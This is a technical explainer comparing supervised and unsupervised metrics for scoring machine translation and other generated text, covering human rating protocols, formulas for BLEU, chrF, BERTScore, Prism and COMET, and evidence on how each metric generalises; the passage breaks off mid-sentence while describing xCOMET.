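# Supervised and unsupervised metrics for generated text: agreement with human judgments and generalisation

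## Scoring generated text with and without human ratings

An automatic metric is a program that scores the quality of machine-written text without a person reading it. Developers of translation, summarisation and dialogue systems rely on these metrics because having people judge every new version is too slow and expensive. Developers build a supervised metric by training a model to predict the ratings people have given to a set of outputs. An unsupervised metric is not trained on such ratings. It may count the words an output shares with a human-written text, compare numerical representations of the two, use the probability that a language model assigns to the output, or prompt a large language model for a score. A common view is that supervised metrics agree better with human ratings and unsupervised metrics generalise better to new material. Most of the evidence comes from machine translation,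 where a yearly public contest has gathered human ratings since 2006.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) uses the Italian sentence *Non parliamo italiano* to illustrate the problem of how a program could recognise the better of two translations. One translation reads "I don't speak Spanish!" and the other reads "We don't speak Italian." A bilingual reader immediately picks the second.

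The traditional method scores each output by how close it is to a reference, which in translation is another version of the same sentence, usually written by a person. The score depends heavily on how closeness is defined. If the reference is "We don't speak Italian", the wrong translation "We don't speak Spanish" shares three of its four words, while the good translation "None of us knows Italian" shares only one. Some metrics use only the source and the output, without a reference, an approach translation researchers call quality estimation.

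References also vary in origin. In 2025, professional translators wrote them from scratch for 14 of the 16 language pairs in the contest run by WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. For 2026, WMT (2026) announced that any references would be machine translations that people had corrected or that an automatic process had selected and reviewed. A metric that compares a translation with such a reference partly measures how similar the translation is to another machine's output.

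### How people rate translations

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings, which they have collected under several protocols. In direct assessment (DA), raters give each output a single score between 0 and 100. WMT adopted DA as its official rating in 2017, after years of asking people to rank outputs against one another (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024, *Error Span Annotation*). One rater may give 70 to an output that another would give 85, so WMT has also published standardised scores, which express each rating relative to that rater's own average and spread.

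Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scores text by its errors instead of by an overall impression. Trained annotators mark each error, give it a category such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and grade its severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) assigns 1 point to a minor error, 5 to a major error, 0.1 to a minor punctuation error, and 25 to a passage too garbled to mark individual errors. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors, resampled the data to see how stable the ranking of systems stayed under each, and found that 5 best balanced stability with the ability to distinguish systems.

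Freitag's team added points up from 0, so 25 was the worst possible score. WMT (2025) subtracts them from 0, so higher is better. A rater would probably find two major errors in "I don't speak Spanish!", the wrong speaker and the wrong language, and score it −10. Kocmi and colleagues point out that if a text scoring −10 is repeated with the same errors, it scores −20, although the translation is no worse.

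They estimate that MQM can cost up to ten times as much per passage as DA, so their own protocol, Error Span Annotation (ESA), is a compromise between the two. The rater marks major and minor errors without classifying them by type, then gives a score from 0 to 100 with the marks visible. In their English–German data, a translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" that used the German verb for entering data scored 70. A translated list of vegetables in which collards became cabbages and chard became lard scored 17. WMT used ESA for most language pairs in 2025 and chose a contrastive version for 2026, in which the rater sees three translations of the same document side by side.

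All of these ratings depend heavily on who gives them. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-rate outputs from WMT 2020 with MQM. Crowd workers had ranked one human Chinese–English translation last of nine, but the professionals ranked it second of ten, behind only the other human translation. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did. Even experts using the same protocol can differ widely. Kocmi and colleagues found that one MQM team marked 0.53 errors per passage and another marked 3.37 on the same English–German translations.

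The newest protocols have narrowed these gaps only a little. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had pairs of professionals score the same Japanese translations. Their scores differed by 20 points on average when the screen showed one translation at a time, and by 17 when it showed three. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that WMT's ESA annotations covered only 21% of the errors that highly skilled translators marked.

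This matters especially for supervised metrics, because a metric fitted to crowd ratings will tend to reproduce the crowd's preferences and oversights, and will score higher for doing so when tested against more crowd ratings.

### Segments, systems and the shared task

A segment-level score applies to a single output, which in translation used to mean a sentence and at WMT now means a longer passage. A system-level score applies to a whole translation system and is usually the mean of its segment scores. A user needs segment-level scores to catch bad translations before publication and system-level scores to decide which of two systems to deploy. Random errors on single segments tend to cancel out in the mean, so a metric can rank systems well even if its scores for individual segments are unreliable, but averaging does not remove a steady bias in favour of one system.

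Meta-evaluation means testing metrics against human ratings. Its main venue is WMT's shared task, where every entrant scores the same data. The organisers collect translations from many systems, have people rate them, and measure how closely each metric follows the ratings. The 2025 edition included 48 metrics and covered 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems in each. WMT (2026) listed 21 pairs for the 2026 edition, including English into Northern Sámi and Ligurian.

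WMT also supplies most of the training data. The organisers release ratings from earlier years, and have offered entrants DA ratings from 2016 to 2022, MQM ratings from 2020 to 2024 and ESA ratings from 2025. A supervised metric is therefore often tested on data from the same series it was trained on, with similar kinds of text and similar raters. In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) asked how much of these metrics' strong record comes from this match.

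### Four kinds of metric

The same paper sorts translation metrics into four types by how they produce a score. Its labels refer to pre-training, which is a model's first, general training on large amounts of text, for example by predicting hidden words, and to fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller collection made for one purpose. Here, that collection consists of translations with human ratings.

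| Type | How the score arises | Examples | Fitted to human quality ratings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface form | Hand-written rules compare the words or characters of output and reference | BLEU, chrF, TER | No |
| Pre-trained + algorithm | A fixed formula turns a pre-trained model's word representations or probabilities into a score | BERTScore, Prism | No |
| Pre-trained + fine-tuned | A pre-trained model undergoes further training to predict human ratings | COMET, UniTE, BLEURT | Yes |
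| Pre-trained + prompt | A large language model receives the text with an instruction to assess it | GEMBA, AutoMQM | No |

Only the fine-tuned type is supervised. WMT calls these metrics "trained", which is slightly confusing because two of the other types also contain a trained model.

A metric built on a large language model can be either supervised or unsupervised. In the 2025 contest, MetricX-25 was supervised because its developers had fine-tuned its underlying model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, on DA and MQM ratings from 2015 to 2023. The organisers also prompted twelve general-purpose language models with a single template, without fine-tuning or worked examples, so those entries were unsupervised. People call both kinds of metric "LLM judges", so the term does not indicate whether a metric was built using human ratings.

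A metric that uses a model trained on human ratings is supervised, even if someone else trained the model. In 2025, one team rescaled the scores of an existing COMET model without any further training. The team described this as a zero-shot setting, which usually means that a model has had no training for the task, but it rightly declared the metric supervised because human ratings had already shaped the COMET model.

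### Cases near the line

BERTScore is the standard example of an unsupervised metric built on a neural network. It measures how similar the words of the output are to those of the reference, using vectors from a pre-trained model such as BERT. Such a model computes a new set of vectors at each layer, so someone has to choose which layer to use. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, chose the layer whose scores agreed best with human ratings from WMT 2016. For the large version of RoBERTa, which they used for English, this was layer 17 of 24. The choice mattered because agreement dropped markedly in the final layers of the models they tried.

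BERTScore's default settings depend partly on human ratings. The metric is still unsupervised in the sense used here, because the ratings determined only one whole number per model and left the model's weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning can adjust every weight. Choosing a single whole number leaves little room to fit the habits of particular raters or the vocabulary of news articles.

Prompts can also make it harder to classify a metric as supervised or unsupervised. One 2025 entry, MR7.2.1, prompted a version of Gemma 3, but its developers wrote the prompt with the help of an optimiser, a program that searches for wordings that perform better on example data. They declared the metric supervised. Searching for a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, as choosing a layer for BERTScore does, but there are far more possible prompts than layers. This is a difference of degree, and it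 seems reasonable to follow the developers' label.

Prompted language models count as unsupervised metrics because nobody fitted them to predict ratings collected for this task, such as DA or MQM scores. However, developers commonly train chat models on human feedback, for instance by asking people which of two answers they prefer. These preferences are human judgments of text quality, and they may well help a model assess translations. A good result from a prompted model is therefore only weak evidence that human judgments are unnecessary.

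Zouhar and colleagues note that the prompted metrics they tested relied on closed models with unpublished training procedures, so they could not know what data had gone into them. WMT's past ratings are public and may have been in that data. If they were, a test on old WMT data would make the models look better than they are.

Many unsupervised metrics contain a model that learned from human work other than ratings of generated text. Prism uses a neural paraphrasing model, and MoverScore, a relative of BERTScore, uses a version of BERT fine-tuned on sentence pairs that people had labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. When Zhang and colleagues used that version of BERT in a variant of BERTScore, agreement with human ratings rose on all seven language pairs they tested, with the correlation on German–English rising from 0.681 to 0.701. These metrics still count as unsupervised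 because the labels don't rate how good a translation is.

### Two claims

By the time supervised metrics became dominant, Zhang's team had warned that metrics trained on ratings need costly judgments for each dataset and risk generalising poorly to new domains. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) had also described a trade-off in *BLEURT*. A fully learned metric can fit the ratings closely, but a metric like BERTScore, which applies hand-written rules to a model's representations, is more robust because it does not assume that the test data resemble any training data.

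"BLEURT: Learning Robust Metrics for Text Generation" lists two ways in which the text being scored can differ from a supervised metric's training data. The domain can change, say from news to medicine. Quality can also change as translation systems improve, so a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may be unable to tell the best systems of 2019 apart. BLEURT, itself a supervised metric, was designed to avoid the trade-off between agreeing with human ratings and generalising to new text.

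There are two independent claims about fitting a metric to human ratings. The first is that it raises the metric's agreement with people. The second is that it makes the metric generalise less well, so that a supervised metric loses more agreement than an unsupervised one under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the data used for fitting. The organisers of the 2022 shared task accepted the first claim and rejected the second, writing that fine-tuned metrics were both better and robust across domains. Zouhar and colleagues quote that verdict to challenge it.

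The weaker version of the second claim is that a supervised metric loses part of its lead on unfamiliar material, and the stronger version is that it falls behind unsupervised metrics. COMET lost much of its lead on biomedical texts but was still the best metric that Zouhar and colleagues tested there. Anyone choosing a metric for a new kind of text mostly needs to know whether the stronger version is true.

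To test the first claim, we can compare both kinds of metric on ratings that resemble the training data. Testing the second requires ratings from elsewhere (another domain, language or task, or a better generation of systems) and a way to separate the effect of training on ratings from the effect of the underlying model. COMET and BERTScore are useful for this because both can run on the same pre-trained model, XLM-RoBERTa-large. If they share that model and COMET's agreement with human ratings still falls more than BERTScore's on unfamiliar texts, the pre-trained model is unlikely to be the reason.

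## Metrics that use no human ratings

An unsupervised metric has no human ratings to learn from, so its designer has to decide what good output looks like and write that assumption into a formula or a prompt.

### Shared words and characters

BLEU, which dates from 2002, measures how much of the output's wording also appears in the reference. It counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, and for each length from one to four it computes the precision

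$$p_n = \frac{\text{number of the output's } n\text{-grams that match the reference}}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in the output}}$$

Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so an output gains nothing by repeating a common word. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \min\left(1,\ e^{1-r/c}\right)$$

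Here *c* is the length of the output and *r* is the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a system could reach high precision by producing only the few words most likely to be right. An output half as long as its reference keeps about 37% of its score.

For the mistranslation "We don't speak Spanish", compared with "We don't speak Italian", BLEU's four precisions are 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 0. The zero makes their product zero, although three of the four words match. Developers therefore usually pool the counts over a whole test set before computing BLEU. Versions for single sentences replace zero counts with small positive values, a correction called smoothing.

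Pooling gives long sentences more weight. If a 40-word sentence has 30 matching words and a 10-word sentence has 2, the pooled precision is 32/50, or 0.64, while the average of the two sentences' precisions is 0.475. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2025), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, found that averaging over sentences agreed better with human ratings from WMT 2023 than pooling did. However, one of their results suggests a mistake in the calculation, so the advantage of averaging may be smaller than they report. They also computed pooled BLEU on 1,000 random resamples of each test set. The mean of those scores should have been close to pooled BLEU on the full set, but across 492 sets of system outputs the two correlated at only 0.53.

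chrF applies the same idea to characters. It computes precision and recall (the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output) for character n-grams of length one to six, averages each over the six lengths, and combines the averages *P* and *R* in an F-score:

$$\text{chrF} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

*chrF (character n-gram F-score)*, a help page from the translation software vendor Language Weaver, gives chrF's usual setting as β = 2, which treats recall as twice as important as precision. Recall already penalises omissions, so chrF needs no brevity penalty. Matching character sequences also gives partial credit for "speaks" where the reference has "speak", which helps in languages whose words take many endings.

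Both metrics reward outputs for sharing wording with the reference, so they can give a valid paraphrase a low score. Thompson and Post (2020), in *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing*, scored several variants of the reference "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid." The accurate paraphrase "Jason attended the University of Madrid" got a sentence-level BLEU of 41.1, while an incorrect version that only replaced Madrid with Berlin got 78.3. Extra references help only a little, because a sentence can have millions of valid paraphrases.

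### Similarity between embeddings

BERTScore allows approximate matches. It splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its pre-trained model gives each token an embedding, a vector that depends on both the token and the surrounding sentence. The word "bank" therefore has a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan".

The similarity $s_{ij}$ between output token *i* and reference token *j* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. BERTScore matches every token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the results in each direction. For an output of *m* tokens and a reference of *k* tokens:

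$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j s_{ij}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_i s_{ij}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the output has two tokens and the reference three, with these similarities:

| | Reference token 1 | Reference token 2 | Reference token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output token 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Output token 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Precision averages the highest value in each row, which gives (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. Recall averages the highest value in each column, which gives (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.70. F1 is 2 × 0.85 × 0.70 / 1.55, or about 0.77. Recall is lower because no output token closely matches the second reference token, as would happen if a translation left out a word.

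In practice, BERTScore's values fall in a narrow range, which makes them hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version, (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*), where *b* is the average score of a million random sentence pairs. If *b* were 0.80, a raw score of 0.95 would become 0.75. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of systems.

YiSi-1, an earlier metric whose matching method inspired BERTScore's, gives more weight to rare words, on the view that "Italian" matters more to the meaning of a sentence than "the". The weight is the word's inverse document frequency (idf). BERTScore has the same weighting as an option and computes it from the *M* reference sentences in the test set:

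$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log\frac{\text{number of references that contain } w}{M}$$

A word's weight is 0 if it occurs in every reference and 4.6 if it occurs in one of a hundred. If the three reference tokens in the example had weights of 2, 0.5 and 2, recall would be (2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.8) / 4.5 = 0.80 instead of 0.70, because the poorly matched token would count for less. Zhang's team found that this weighting made little difference for translation, but for image captions it raised the correlation between BERTScore's recall and human judgments from 0.888 to 0.917. YiSi-1 originally used vectors that ignored context and switched to BERT's in 2019.

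MoverScore, from Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, treats the comparison as a transport problem. Each token holds a share of its text's total weight, and the metric finds the cheapest way to move the output's weight onto the reference's tokens:

$$\min_{F}\ \sum_{i}\sum_{j} C_{ij}F_{ij}$$

$C_{ij}$ is the distance between two embeddings and $F_{ij}$ is the weight that moves between them. Every reference token must receive exactly its share of the weight, whereas BERTScore lets several output tokens match the same reference token. In the example, with equal weights and one minus the similarity as the distance, the second reference token has to take a third of the total weight from tokens that match it poorly, and the sum of the distances, weighted by $F_{ij}$, is 0.32. Zhang's team added MoverScore's other refinements to BERTScore and found that transport did not consistently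 outperform the simpler matching.

All three metrics are based on the assumption that two texts mean the same thing if their tokens have similar embeddings. This can fail when the output drops a word like "not". For example, the reference might be "The drug is not safe" and the output "The drug is safe". If the four shared words match at 0.95 and the best match for "not" is 0.60, precision is 0.95, recall is 0.88 and F1 is 0.91. An accurate paraphrase whose tokens all matched at 0.85 would score lower. Weighting tokens by rarity would probably raise the incorrect output's score further, since "not" is a common word and its poor match would count for less.

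Zhang's team found similar errors when they ranked 560 German–English translations by BERTScore and by human rating. One translation, which changed "His car was still running in the driveway" to "His car was still in the driveway", ranked 49th by BERTScore but 299th by human rating. Another, which referred to English instead of German, ranked 131st by BERTScore but 558th by human rating. BERTScore also ranked some accurate translations too low. One that gave a man's height as 1.80 metres instead of the equivalent 5ft 11in ranked 551st by BERTScore but 124th by human rating.

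### Likelihood under a model

Prism and BARTScore give one text to a model as input and compute how probable the other text would be as the model's output. The model does not write anything of its own. The program steps through the existing text and records the probability of each token, given the input and the tokens before it. For an input *x* and a text *y* of |*y*| tokens, the average log probability is

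$$H(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

In an example from Thompson and Post, the reference is "Hello world" and the output is "Hi world". The output's two tokens have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6. The score is the mean of their natural logarithms, −1.20 and −0.51, which is −0.86. The highest possible score is 0.

Prism's model is a translation system that Thompson and Post trained on 99.8 million sentence pairs in 39 languages. They turn it into a paraphraser by having it "translate" from a language into the same language, for example from Czech into Czech, which it never did in training. An ordinary paraphraser learns to change the wording, but an exact copy of the reference ought to get the best score. With a reference, Prism scores both directions:

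$$\text{Prism-ref} = \tfrac{1}{2}H(\text{output}\mid\text{reference}) + \tfrac{1}{2}H(\text{reference}\mid\text{output})$$

They added the second half because the model penalised missing information less than added information. A reference-free version, Prism-src, uses only *H*(output | source).

The Madrid sentences show how this differs from BLEU. The middle column gives *H*(output | reference).

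| Output | Average log probability | Sentence BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Jason went to school at the University of Madrid. | −0.13 | 100.0 |
| Jason attended the University of Madrid. | −0.57 | 41.1 |
| Jason will go to school at the University of Madrid. | −0.99 | 70.8 |
| Jason went to school at the University of Berlin. | −1.06 | 78.3 |
| Jason went school at University of Madrid. | −1.43 | 35.5 |

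Unlike BLEU, the model scores the valid paraphrase above both false sentences. But it also scores the fluent sentence about Berlin above the clumsy one with the right city. "Berlin" has a log probability of −10.34, but averaging it with the ten other tokens, whose mean is −0.14, hides most of that penalty. In a sentence of thirty tokens, the same mistake would lower the average only to about −0.48. This dilution matters more now that WMT scores longer passages.

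Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021) extend the method to other tasks in *BARTScore*. They assume that a good output is easy to generate from the source or the reference, or that either of these is easy to generate from the output. They use BART, a model pre-trained to restore damaged text, and choose the direction of generation according to what they want to measure. The probability of the output given the source measures faithfulness. The probability of the output given the reference serves as precision, and the probability of the reference given the output as recall.

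They also trained BART further on news summaries and paraphrases, which are examples of the task without quality ratings. Adding the words "such as" to the text then raised the correlation with human ratings on German–English by 0.033. They chose this phrase by testing candidates against human ratings from WMT 2018, so this version of the metric uses a little information from ratings, as BERTScore does because Zhang's team used ratings to choose its layers.

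Likelihood metrics are least reliable on fluent text that misreports its source. Yuan's team tested BARTScore on 239 very short news summaries from the XSum dataset that people had labelled for factual correctness. Its correlation with the human labels was 0.009, compared with 0.661 on summaries from another news dataset, CNN/Daily Mail. A version of BART had written the XSum summaries, and BART plausibly gives a high probability to the kind of sentence it writes, whether or not the sentence is true. This can't be the whole explanation, since BERTScore's correlation was only 0.024 on the same summaries.

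### Prompting a language model

GEMBA asks a language model to assess a translation instead of calculating its quality with a formula. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) gave GPT models the source, the translation and, in some versions, a reference. One prompt requests a score from 0 to 100, where 0 means "no meaning preserved" and 100 means "perfect meaning and grammar", and the program extracts the number from the reply. A different prompt, reprinted in *When LLMs Struggle* (2025), tells the model that it is an experienced translation evaluator and asks for a score out of 100 without defining either end of the scale.

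A follow-up, GEMBA-MQM, has GPT-4 list the errors and their severity, much as a human MQM annotator would, and converts the list into a score with fixed weights. An error list is more useful to a developer than a score alone because it shows what to fix. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a single prompt that returns a score, an error list, suggested corrections and a full corrected translation. It works with open models of fewer than 30 billion parameters.

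These metrics depend on a model having learned a standard of quality close to that of human raters during its general training, and on its being able to apply that standard on request. Weaker models fall short of this, and Kocmi and Federmann found that GEMBA worked only with GPT-3.5 and larger models. Results from the small models in *CompactQE* suggest that the required model size has since fallen. If a closed model is used, its provider can change or withdraw it, and then nobody can reproduce the earlier scores.

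### Why these metrics might carry over

An unsupervised metric has few or no settings fitted to ratings, so it is unlikely to be tuned to the quirks of one domain or one group of raters. BLEU, for example, counts n-grams the same way in a drug leaflet and a football report.

Zouhar and colleagues used the average of BLEU, chrF and TER (which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference) as a baseline that should behave the same in every domain. This assumption is reasonable, but a fixed formula can still work better on some texts than on others. Medical writing uses standard terms, so two good translations of a medical abstract probably share more words than two good translations of a chat message. If so, word overlap would be a better guide to quality in medicine than in chat.

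A paraphrase recognition experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives the argument some support. They compared metrics with classifiers trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora, labelled as duplicates or not. The test pairs were made by swapping words, as in "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". On a measure where 0.5 is chance, a classifier based on BERT fell from 0.963 on ordinary pairs to 0.351 on swapped ones, while BERTScore fell only from 0.761 to 0.685.

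However, BLEU fell from 0.707 to 0.527 even though it is not trained. The classifier recovered to 0.831 once its training data included swapped pairs. The labels also marked whether two sentences were paraphrases, which is a simpler question than how good a translation is.

Developers can also adapt some unsupervised metrics to a new domain without collecting ratings. When Zouhar's team trained XLM-RoBERTa further on text from the test domain, BERTScore improved but COMET did not.

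Most of these metrics still depend on a good reference. Thompson and Post found that Prism agreed more closely with human judgments when it had a reference than when it had only the source, in every language pair except German–Czech. That was also the only pair in which Prism's own model translated better than the best system it was scoring. On Chinese–English, the model was 19.2 BLEU points behind the best system. A reference apparently lets a metric judge translations that its own model could not have produced, and a poor reference would help much less.

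The tokeniser, the program that splits text into units, also affects scores. BLEU compares words, so its score for Chinese or Japanese, which are written without spaces between words, depends on where the tokeniser divides the text. chrF mostly avoids this problem. BERT's tokeniser splits a word that isn't in its vocabulary into fragments that are, and in a rare language these may be too short to carry much meaning.

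Metrics that use a pre-trained model also depend on which languages the model was trained on. Prism's model was not trained on Gujarati. For translations from English into Gujarati, Prism's correlation with human ratings was 0.313, compared with 0.558 for BERTScore and 0.568 for EED, which only counts character edits. For translations from Gujarati into English, where the output and the reference are both in English, Prism correlated with human ratings about as well as BERTScore did.

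Cavalin and colleagues note that neural metrics have progressed mostly in the hundred or so languages with the most data, while almost 7,000 others lack enough even to train a translation system. For many of those languages, BLEU and chrF may be the only practical options.

### Metrics without references or parallel text

Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *UScore*, use a stricter definition of "unsupervised". They count references as a form of human supervision, and also parallel text, which consists of sentences paired with their translations. By this standard Prism is supervised, because its model learned from parallel text. UScore needs only separate collections of ordinary text in the two languages, and it builds everything else from them:

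1. It starts with a multilingual version of BERT and compares sentences across languages using a transport cost like MoverScore's.
2. It searches 40,000 unpaired sentences in each language for likely translations and keeps the best-scoring 5%.
3. It extracts word pairs from these sentences and uses them to adjust the embeddings, so that words with the same meaning lie closer together across languages.
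4. It repeats the search on 4 million sentences per language and trains a translation model on the results. The model's translation of the source then serves as a substitute reference.
5. It combines the output's similarity to the source and to the substitute reference with a language model's score for fluency. It adds a comparison of whole-sentence embeddings, which it also learns from mined pairs.

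On German–English data from WMT 2016, the substitute reference and the fluency score together raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.28 to 0.49. Averaged over that year's language pairs, the full metric reached 0.56. BLEU, which used real references, reached 0.48, and COMET-QE, a supervised reference-free metric, reached 0.66. On Russian–German, which was not in COMET-QE's training data, UScore beat COMET-QE by 9 points on a 100-point scale. This would be expected if supervised metrics generalise less well, but it is only one language pair.

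UScore also depends on human ratings more than its design suggests. Belouadi and Eger chose the weights for combining its parts by checking them against human ratings, which they acknowledge is a form of supervision. When they weighted the parts equally instead, the average barely changed on WMT 2016 but fell from 0.40 to 0.32 on the dataset that includes Russian–German. A compromise that kept the weight on fluency low reached 0.38 on that dataset.

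The mined sentence pairs also contain factual errors. One pair matched "Uruguay was seventh" with a sentence meaning "Russia was second", and a metric trained on such pairs may fail to detect wrong names and numbers. UScore did worse than some metrics built with parallel text on a dataset that includes Sinhala, probably in part because multilingual BERT had not been trained on that language.

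## Metrics trained on human ratings

The developer of a supervised metric chooses a model and a set of ratings, but doesn't have to write down what makes a translation good. Most of these metrics use regression, which means predicting a number, and their developers measure the mistakes by the mean squared error. If people gave output *i* the rating $y_i$ and the metric gave it the score $\hat{y}_i$, the error over *N* outputs is

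$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

A score of 60 for an output that people rated 80 adds 400 to the sum, and a score of 75 adds 25. The training program calculates how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect *L*, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers *L*, and repeats this with successive batches of rated outputs.

### COMET

The translation company Unbabel released COMET in 2020. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, describe a metric that calculates its score in three steps:

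1. XLM-RoBERTa processes the source, the output and the reference separately and produces a vector for every token at every layer. BERTScore's developers picked a single layer by hand, but COMET takes a weighted average of all the layers and learns the weights from the ratings.
2. COMET averages the token vectors of each text, which leaves one vector each for the source (**s**), the output (**h**) and the reference (**r**).
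3. It joins these vectors and several combinations of them into one long vector, which a small neural network, the regressor, turns into a score.

The long vector is

$$\mathbf{x} = [\,\mathbf{h};\ \mathbf{r};\ \mathbf{h}\odot\mathbf{s};\ \mathbf{h}\odot\mathbf{r};\ |\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{s}|;\ |\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{r}|\,]$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component. Suppose the vectors had only two components, with (0.8, 0.1) for the output and (0.7, 0.6) for the reference. Their product would be (0.56, 0.06) and their absolute difference (0.1, 0.5). The two texts evidently differ in whatever the second component represents. BERTScore's cosine has no way of giving one component more importance than another, but COMET's regressor can learn that a difference in the second component lowers human ratings a great deal and a difference in the first hardly at all.

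The source vector appears only in combination with the output. When Rei and colleagues added it on its own to one version, agreement with human ratings improved by an average of 0.0009 in 8 of 18 language pairs. They suspected that the pre-trained model doesn't align the vectors of different languages well enough for the source vector to help on its own.

XLM-RoBERTa already contains a lot of information about language when this training starts, while the regressor starts from random weights. The regressor's first scores are therefore meaningless, and updating XLM-RoBERTa to correct them could damage it. To prevent this, the developers left XLM-RoBERTa unchanged during the first pass through the data. They then trained both parts together, setting XLM-RoBERTa's learning rate to a third of the rate used for the regressor in the first pass.

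The same design works with different kinds of rating. One early version was trained on 173,000 translations, each labelled with the amount of editing a human needed to correct it. Another, trained on MQM scores for only 12,000 customer-support messages, did about as well for most translations out of English. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, then trained a version on DA scores. They used a larger XLM-RoBERTa, froze its lowest layer, and updated the other layers more slowly the lower they were, hoping that the metric would work better on new language pairs. They did not test whether these changes helped. Zouhar and colleagues followed a later recipe, which trains COMET first on the plentiful DA scores and then on the scarcer MQM scores.

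### Harsh and lenient raters

Suppose two people rate equally good translations, and one gives 60 and the other 90. COMET has no information about who gave which rating, so the score with the lowest squared error is 75, which is 15 points off both times. Developers often remove part of this conflict before training by standardising the ratings, as WMT has done with DA scores. A rating *y* from rater *a* becomes the z-score

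$$z = \frac{y - \mu_a}{\sigma_a}$$

Here $\mu_a$ is the average of the rater's scores and $\sigma_a$ is their standard deviation. A score of 70 becomes −1 if the rater averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and +0.5 if the rater averages 60 with a standard deviation of 20.

When Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET on raw MQM scores, they found training "very unstable" and had to normalise each annotator's scores. They point to large differences between annotators. Squaring the errors probably makes the instability worse. If one annotator gives a passage −2 and a stricter one gives a similar passage −20, a metric that predicts −4 for both has squared errors of 4 and 256, so the stricter annotator has far more influence on the next change to the weights. A batch with more of the lenient annotator's work then pulls the weights back.

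Normalising can also remove real differences in quality. If one rater received mostly good translations, subtracting that rater's average makes those translations look ordinary. This may be why z-scores improved agreement on single segments but could make the ranking of whole systems worse in earlier experiments with Google's MetricX (reported in *ReMedy*, Tan and Monz, 2025).

### BLEURT and synthetic errors

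BLEURT feeds the reference and the output to BERT as a single input, so every layer can relate the words of one text to the words of the other. COMET compares its three texts only after reducing each to one vector. BLEURT also has a simpler last step than COMET, a single linear layer that computes the score from the BERT vector that represents the whole input.

Sellam and colleagues had only 5,360 rated translations to train on for their WMT 2017 test, far too few to cover every way a text can go wrong. Before training on the ratings, they therefore trained the metric on errors that they produced automatically. They made about 6.5 million altered versions of 1.8 million Wikipedia passages, some by blanking out words and having BERT fill the gaps, and others by machine-translating the passage into another language and back. They also deleted random words from about 30% of these versions.

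At this stage BLEURT learned to predict nine values for each pair of original and altered text. Three came from BLEU, BERTScore and ROUGE, an overlap measure common in summarisation. Four were likelihoods from translation models, similar to those Prism uses. The last two were a classifier's estimate of whether one text follows from the other and a label for the method that produced the altered text. None of these values requires human ratings, so BLEURT first learns to imitate several unsupervised metrics and then learns from human ratings.

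Training BLEURT on BERTScore, the classifier's estimates or the translation likelihoods improved its later agreement with human ratings, while training it on BLEU or ROUGE reduced that agreement. Sellam and colleagues kept BLEU and ROUGE because these overlap measures might agree better with human ratings on some future task. The synthetic stage as a whole raised BLEURT's results in the shared task and made it more robust when the test translations were much better than the training ones.

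### Learning to mark errors

COMETKiwi, the reference-free member of the COMET family, joins the source and the output into one input, as BLEURT does with the reference and the output. In *CometKiwi*, Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) first trained the metric on 657,000 DA ratings from 24 language pairs. They included references at this stage, although the finished metric doesn't use them, because pairing the same rating with different inputs provides extra training examples. They then continued training without references and, for some models, added a second task of labelling each word of the translation as OK or BAD.

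They also tested how many ratings a new language pair needs. For four pairs without official training data, they added 500 rated translations each. In one of their models, the average correlation with human ratings on those pairs rose from 0.529 to 0.552. The average over the eight other pairs stayed at 0.688, though English–Marathi fell from 0.574 to 0.549. A year later, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scaling up COMETKIWI* that larger versions of COMETKiwi achieved correlations up to 10 points higher on a 100-point scale.

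xCOMET, from Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), *xCOMET*, combines a score with a list of errors. It labels every token of the translation as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. Its training loss mixes two parts:

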